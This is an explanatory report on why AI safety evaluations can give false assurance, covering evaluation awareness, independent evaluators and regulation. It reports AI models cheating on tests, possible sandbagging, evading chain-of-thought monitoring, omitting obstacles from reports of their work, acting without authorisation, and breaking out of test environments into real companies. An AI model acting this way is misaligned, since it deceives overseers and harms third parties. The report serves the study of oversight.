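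Anyone who had taken the 95% as proof that the assistant was safe for patients would have been badly misled, because the score measured only the model and the harm also depends on the user. But the study doesn't show that tests understate danger in general. If amateurs are just as bad at using a model's instructions for a weapon, a test of the model alone would overstate that risk.

The product may also differ from what the evaluators tested. Most benchmarks send questions through an API, which lets other software use the model, but the public mostly uses a chat window, where the developer adds its own instructions and filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through both the API and the chat window. Average accuracy differed by two or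 three percentage points. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight points and, on one benchmark, changed which setting scored higher. In some cases the model refused a question in one setting and answered it in the other. Small differences in the average can matter a great deal if a safety decision relies on the model refusing one particular kind of request.

### Models that recognise a test

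A model can recognise a test even when developers have made it resemble real use. Anthropic looks for this in the transcripts of its automated behaviour audits. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines each transcript, and an AI judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

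These percentages don't show how inaccurate the audit results are. In cheema's view, Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model may be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or more reckless because it thinks nothing real is at stake. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison handled safety warnings worse in the test than in real use, which shows that the direction of the difference can be surprising. Until developers measure the effect, a regulator can't correct for it by lowering the score.

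A fall in how often a model says it is being tested is also hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI was cautious about this result. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Reading a model's internal states should help show which explanation is right, but Anthropic acknowledges that its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

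A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The result would look the same as a real lack of ability. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's August 2026 risk assessment considers that people could instruct a model to underperform, or that the model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they might have more than the company believes.

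Evaluators can try to prevent sandbagging by training the model on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work for skills that people already have, such as exploiting known types of security flaw. It can't work for a skill that no human has, because nobody can write the examples. Evaluators also use "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently cause harm without anyone noticing. If the model tries to cause harm, evaluators have found a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be well-behaved or may have recognised the test. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more convincing.

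### A measurement that broke down

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, often reports a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is less than five times the lower, so the estimate is imprecise but still useful.

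In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way and could not get a usable estimate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that setup. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

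| How METR treated attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures would understate the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do and produces a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the interval then extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so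 other evaluators might have obtained three different numbers.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about what is plausible, and such reasoning would miss a model that broke with the trend.

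METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access at the company.

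Measurements also become less useful as models approach a perfect score. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 almost completely solves an internal long task on which earlier models managed between half and three quarters. A score near the maximum shows only the least the model can do, because the test has no harder problems. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but thought it unlikely.

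### Tests that come too late

Even an accurate test can come too late to prevent harm. Developers test models at intervals and look for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If the precursors are absent, developers assume they can safely continue until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model may develop both the precursors and the dangerous abilities between two tests. One improvement in training could even produce both at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also raises the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

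Testing a model after training may still be early enough to prevent misuse, since the developer can withhold the model, provided nobody steals the weights. Withholding it offers much less protection against a system that acts on its own, because the developer has to run the system to train and test it. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that training and internal use could themselves lead to a loss of control.

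In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its data processing systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. OpenAI had been running an internal cybersecurity evaluation of its models before release. The models became focused on solving it and looked for information about it outside the test environment.

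No release test could have prevented this, because the harm occurred during the kind of testing that is supposed to inform the release decision. Even a test with a perfect detection rate would have made no difference if OpenAI had run it in the same environment. In one sense the evaluation succeeded, since it established beyond doubt that the models could break into a well-known technology company, but the containment around it failed. A rule that requires strong containment only after a model has scored badly can't protect anyone during the test itself.

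KTVU lists similar incidents at three developers besides OpenAI, including the break-ins by Claude models. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran that test.

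Good elicitation makes a test more dangerous, because evaluators remove a model's protections and give it capable tools to see everything it can do. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations normally run models without the safeguards on released versions, and its own models were running this way when they broke into real systems. The company has since temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that give models internet access, and it monitors the remaining web-search tests in real time. Cutting off the internet makes an escape less likely, but it also makes the test less like real use, where many models have internet access.

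## How do test results create more confidence than they justify?

Evaluators often know what their tests can miss, and careful ones write it down. But few of the people who act on a result ran the test or will read the full report. Most rely on a summary, which can easily omit these limits.

### How qualifications get lost

Suppose evaluators report that a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, and that it may have recognised the test. The developer might summarise this by saying that the evaluations found no harmful answers. An official might then tell a minister in a briefing that the model passed its safety tests. Nobody lied, and each writer only shortened the previous account, but the minister's briefing leaves out both qualifications.

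OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, together with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the system card's main findings, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. These last two findings make the similar alignment results less reassuring, because a model that recognises more tests could match its predecessor's scores while behaving worse in real use.

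OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with better results at lower cost, and "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of its seven headings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra to establish stronger safeguards, but mentioned none of the three qualifications. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Yet OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 Astra back partly because of how the model reported its work to users, and leaving out known obstacles is a failure of the same kind.

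Bloomberg's article wasn't wrong, and anyone who wanted the qualifications could find them in the card. One launch also can't show how often this happens. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for a related problem: people turning an AI system's weakly supported answers into polished documents that no longer show the doubt. The paper applies the term to AI output, but it also fits test reports.

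Risk levels can also hide uncertainty. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, analysed the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy as a measurement model. Anthropic cannot observe the risk of catastrophe, so it estimates that risk from test scores and red-team findings, then assigns the AI model a risk level. Kasirzadeh found that the policy lacked a rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds, and called for ways to hold developers accountable when they set a level too low.

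Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 45% with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal curve and nobody knows anything else about the model, there is about a 31% chance that its true score is above the threshold. Someone who sees only the model's level learns that it is below the threshold, but not how uncertain that result is.

A single capability rating can also hide disagreement between evaluators. According to thezvi, some of OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi guesses that the model detected that it was being evaluated and held back. OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capabilities simply as "High". The hidden disagreement matters less here because that rating requires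 safeguards anyway.

### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and policies increasingly ask for conclusions that tests can't support. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A regulator who treats it as an educated guess isn't falsely assured, because false assurance means trusting a claim more than the evidence justifies.

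The main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. A clean result is therefore equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence either way. This argument fully applies only to a model that hides its objective perfectly. If a model slips up once in a thousand tests, evaluators who run enough tests might catch it.

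Seth and Sankarapu accept ordinary testing for simpler claims, for instance that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within a stated limit. They would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

Examining a model's internals can help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. The classifier caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators normally don't have the access needed to repeat this. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access required to produce the evidence a law relies on and the access independent verifiers have. They also think the methods for reading a model's internals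 aren't mature enough yet, so more access alone would not close the gap.

### How the 21 instruments were coded

Seth and Sankarapu looked for this gap in 21 instruments, including binding laws, voluntary codes, company frameworks and one vetoed bill. For each, they asked what developers are supposed to do, what would have to be true of the model for that to make sense, what evidence would count, and how much access that evidence depends on. They then rated each instrument green if verifiers can already check the claims, amber if they could check them partly or with better access arrangements, and red if they would need access that nobody provides at scale.

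Seth and Sankarapu conclude that no instrument asks only for things that independent verifiers can check. They rated sixteen instruments amber and three red. They placed Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, between green and amber, and gave a United Nations resolution no colour rating.

Whether California's SB 53 requires more than developers can prove depends on how it is interpreted. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assessed catastrophic risk. They reason that such a report is meaningful only if the developer can establish, among other things, that its model has no hidden objectives. Outputs and documents can't establish that, so Seth and Sankarapu coded the law red. But a developer could presumably write that its tests can't rule out a hidden objective and still comply. If so, the law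 requires only disclosure, and the danger is that somebody will treat the disclosure as proof.

The colours also don't follow from the access levels alone. SB 53 and the European Union's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have the same access code, outputs plus documents, yet one is red and the other amber. Eight instruments are amber but should be green under the stated rule, because they assume access only to a model's outputs, which outside evaluators already have.

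Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly a judgement about what access verifiers should have, and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal text. They also refer to four red rows, but their table has three. Changing the five most debatable amber codes did not alter their overall conclusion. But that conclusion is almost guaranteed once they read every instrument as requiring claims about hidden objectives, and it is doubtful that all of them do. One example is the 2019 recommendation on AI by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The paper argues much more convincingly that tests can't verify such claims than that all these instruments require them.

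### The expectation gap in auditing

Financial auditing has had a similar problem for decades. Carl Liggio, whom Seth and Sankarapu cite, wrote in 1974 about the "expectation gap" between what auditors can verify and what users of financial statements expect of them. An auditor typically checks a sample of transactions and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. An investor may take a clean opinion as a promise that there is no fraud and that the company will survive, though the auditor promised neither, and may blame the auditor if the company then collapses.

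The audit gap is the difference between what a law presumes and what verifiers can see. It could exist even if every official who applied the law were sceptical, and people could trust test results completely even under a law that presumes very little. False assurance is about belief, so the expectation gap, an older idea from accounting, is a closer match. It also suggests why better tests may not be enough. Auditors can close the expectation gap by verifying more, but it stays open if investors respond to every improvement by expecting even more.

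### Why firms and officials accept weak evidence

Developers can have a financial reason to read test results generously, because they earn nothing from a model they can't release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 seven weeks after it scrapped GPT-6.1. At the time, Bloomberg reports, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days from its stock market debut. Cancelling another release would have been expensive, but this doesn't show that OpenAI read its results too generously.

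Officials have a different reason to rely on tests. They can check whether a test took place and whether the score is under a limit, but they usually can't check whether a model is safe. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A judge could enforce such an order fairly easily by checking whether the verification exists. But once OpenAI had the verification, the order would no longer block deployment, even if the verification covered very little. The attorney general may have asked for an outside check simply because he distrusts OpenAI, and he wouldn't necessarily believe whatever it found.

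Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient", in which three pressures favour quick tests over deeper checks: the rush to deploy, competition between countries, and the convenience of measures that already work. Once lawmakers accept test results as evidence in one law, the drafters of the next are likely to copy it. Seth and Sankarapu say this is a reason to expect the problem to last, but they don't claim to have proved the cause. Some of their evidence is thin. They point out that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that the theme of international AI summits changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Impact" in 2026, but they accept that each change had its own cause.

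Confidence can also grow simply because nothing has gone wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how people come to rely on an AI system more than is justified, because good experiences accumulate while severe failures are too rare to correct their impression of it. People could come to trust a testing regime too much for the same reason.

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, a model that fails its tests never reaches the public, and every dangerous model that passes causes a visible disaster. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a country that tests ten models has about a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. If the tests catch only 30%, it still has a 70% chance. Ten models without a disaster might convince officials that their tests work, but they would probably have had the same experience with much worse tests.

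### Does testing take the place of stronger rules?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think evaluations do more harm than good. An evaluation reduces risk only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and these critics say no outside evaluation has ever forced a developer to hold back a model. They would rather the money and talent went into passing binding laws.

The critics also object that testing reverses the burden of proof. If experts seriously disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, the critics want developers to prove that it won't before they continue. Under a testing regime, a developer can continue until somebody proves that a particular model is dangerous, and evaluators admit that they can't prove a model is safe. The critics add that evaluators depend on developers for access, and that politicians take evaluators' silence about extinction to mean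 the matter isn't urgent. Even a true statement that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe could make non-experts more complacent.

Defenders of evaluations reply that binding laws now exist in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea, and that evaluators helped bring about some of them. Legislators find it easier to require an existing practice than to invent one. American drug regulation developed similarly. The government did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, and by then it could build on several decades of weaker rules.

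The burden-of-proof objection is a good argument against one way of using tests. A law could instead require the developer to show that its model is safe, and treat a clean test result as one piece of evidence among several. Evaluations would then support the rule the critics want.

It is harder to judge whether testing has displaced stronger laws, because nobody knows what would have passed without it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety checks and a way to shut models down. The state later passed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Critics can see SB 53 as a weak replacement for a strong rule, though defenders can answer that SB 1047 had already failed.

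### The model OpenAI didn't release

Tests do sometimes stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

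Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to abandon a task. Jain said it was hard to train a model to persist through obstacles and still respect its limits. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision to scrap the launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

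Other results have led to restrictions instead of a cancelled release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that further evaluations led the company to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

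In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI wrote that it was introducing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, throughout training, and that this would slow its releases. It also disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around its network restrictions in September. OpenAI halted that work because of an actual escape, not a test score.

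OpenAI lost time and money by making these decisions, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers run tests only for show. But OpenAI made them all in response to worrying results, and false assurance comes from clean ones. A company can act on every failure it finds and still read too much into a pass. Its record of acting on failures may even make its passes more convincing. The GPT-6.1 case shows that OpenAI's tests catch some problems, but it doesn't show what share they catch.

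The decision was also voluntary and followed internal tests, so it doesn't refute the critics' narrower claim that no outside evaluation has forced a developer to hold back a model. The press reports did not name the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 did worse, so outsiders can't check how GPT-6.2 did on them.

### Has anyone been falsely reassured?

There is little direct evidence that officials or the public believe tested models are safer than the results justify. Seth and Sankarapu studied the assumptions in legal texts, not people's beliefs. Kasneci and Kasneci do not estimate how common the problems they describe are. The critics of evaluations rely largely on their own conversations with politicians. The coverage of GPT-6.2 shows what one article left out, but not what its readers concluded.

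Some evidence suggests officials have reason to be sceptical of test results. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that developers could game evaluations and that policymakers should be wary of basing decisions on them alone, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Florida's attorney general clearly does not consider OpenAI's own tests sufficient.

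Researchers could test this claim by giving one group of officials a full system card and another the company's summary, then asking both how likely the model is to cause a certain harm and which safeguards they would drop. If the officials who read the summary chose to drop more safeguards, the missing qualifications would be a likely cause. Records of an agency waiving a safeguard because of a clean test result would be even more direct evidence.

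Until someone collects such evidence, the claim that test results have misled officials remains an inference from incentives, legal texts and a few examples. But a rule that allows a safeguard to be dropped after a clean test result can do the same damage even if every official is sceptical, because officials who doubt the result may have no power to require the safeguard.

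## Do independent evaluators solve the problem?

An official who distrusts a developer's test results can ask an outside evaluator to rerun the tests or check how the developer ran them. Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to hope for a clean result, but they rely on the same kinds of tests and usually see only what the developer agrees to show them.

### What an outsider can correct

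Selective reporting is the easiest problem to correct. Suppose 5% of new models have a dangerous flaw, and four independent teams test a model, each with a 30% chance of catching the flaw if it exists. If all four publish whatever they find and all four results are clean, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

Now suppose the developer sees the results first and releases a single clean report. Even if the model is flawed, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the four teams missed the flaw and gave the developer a clean report to release. A reader who sees that report should still put the risk at just under 5%. The only difference between the two cases is who decided what to publish.

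Outsiders may also be fairer when a result depends on judgement, because someone who earns nothing from the launch has less reason to pick a favourable number. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

A second team may also think of something the first one missed. This could explain why one outside evaluator found large improvements in GPT-6.2's biology skills while some of OpenAI's own tests found none. Developers accept this argument for outside testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which describes practice among the industry group's member AI companies, lists independent methods and extra expertise among the benefits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names protection against blind spots as another.

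### What an outsider can't correct

Using independent evaluators does not make the tests better. An independent team can also miss a well-hidden objective, and it may overlook the same situations as the developer.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science supports. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Companies also don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. An evaluator assessing the risk of losing control of AI has to rely largely on judgement, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules. If the evidence behind the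 evaluator's judgement stays secret, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

Evaluators may also have to trust the developer. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, including material withheld from the public. METR still had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it did not think its methods would be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

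### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators need time to build tests, try different prompts and tools, and follow up on strange results. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had access to GPT-6 Astra for four business days. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, says evaluators often need at least 20.

As a rough illustration, if each day of testing had a 5% chance of revealing a danger that exists, four days would reveal it 19% of the time and twenty days 64% of the time. If the chance that the danger exists was 5% beforehand, a clean result would lower it to 4.1% after four days and to 1.9% after twenty. Four days could be worth even less if the evaluators spend the first two getting their software to work.

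AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under, such as time, access and any ties to the developer that could affect their independence. Readers can then discount the result. "SecureBio found little cause for concern" would be a much weaker statement with "in four days" added. Disclosure doesn't give evaluators more time, but they can cite the published standard when they ask the developer for it.

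The outside inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face was short too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had two days on site at first, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. With more time, the researchers could have read more of the material themselves, but probably not all of it. Evaluators investigating large numbers of AI agents will therefore need AI help for some time, and the AI's mistakes will limit even a well-funded inquiry.

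### Testing before the model is finished

Outside evaluators have often tested finished or nearly finished models. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing the final version misses risks that arise while a company develops a model and uses it internally.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with access only to the final model would have seen the same clean result whether later training had removed this habit or only taught the model to be more discreet.

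Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs. The reviewers could examine confidential material and publish only their conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible without giving away its secrets. Detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals its developers don't share, takes skills that building models does not. An outside group can develop those skills once and use them at several companies, though a developer will always know its own training runs better. Apollo adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice, because an arrangement with one cooperative developer wouldn't be enough.

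Apollo and Cotra disagree, at least in emphasis. Apollo offers a way to get some public benefit from evidence that has to stay confidential. Cotra worries that nobody can develop safety standards from conclusions whose evidence they can't see. As a compromise, evaluators could publish their methods and as much of the evidence as possible, and say which conclusions rest on material they had to leave out.

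### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that day that his company would do the same.

Anthropic gave METR the broadest access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them.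 Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the passage. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

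Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterward.

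The consulting firm Accenture is harder to classify. In September Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards with access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The companies were still working out the details. By mid-October, Anthropic described its partnerships with organisations other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

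### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Depending on what each organisation needs, OpenAI will give it some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

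Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal any attempt. Four months is more than twenty times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. But UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and time periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it would make the company look bad.

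METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The search will include failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI, in a footnote, described the scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

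| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Narrow, in the lowest of three tiers |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's" in September; more limited than METR's in October |
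| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
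| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Evaluators described as independent do very different jobs. METR's team at Anthropic can look into how the company behaves in general, while its team at OpenAI studies one training run. A clean report on OpenAI's largest run would be weak evidence about the next run or about how the company uses its models internally. Transluce's work bears most directly on false assurance because Transluce studies what OpenAI's tests leave out, which could affect how far anyone should trust OpenAI's results for other models.

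### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. But a developer still has power over an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can choose a different one next year. CNA reports that experts have raised this concern about both companies, since each selects its own reviewers. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

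Accenture also has a conflict because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A frightening report about Claude could put off some of its clients. ITPro reports that Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still depend on enthusiasm for AI.

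Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI's claims are true.

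An evaluator that works for two rivals has a different kind of conflict of interest. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic therefore separates the METR team from METR's other staff, so that even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool-off" periods, which delay a move between conflicting roles. These barriers protect the developers, but they also make it harder for an evaluator to compare the two companies and notice that one has skipped a precaution the other takes.

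### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx considers these interviews important because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

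Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the evaluators look at. The magazine discloses a conflict of its own, which is that its parent company has sued OpenAI. The magazine's main factual points agree with what Apollo has announced.

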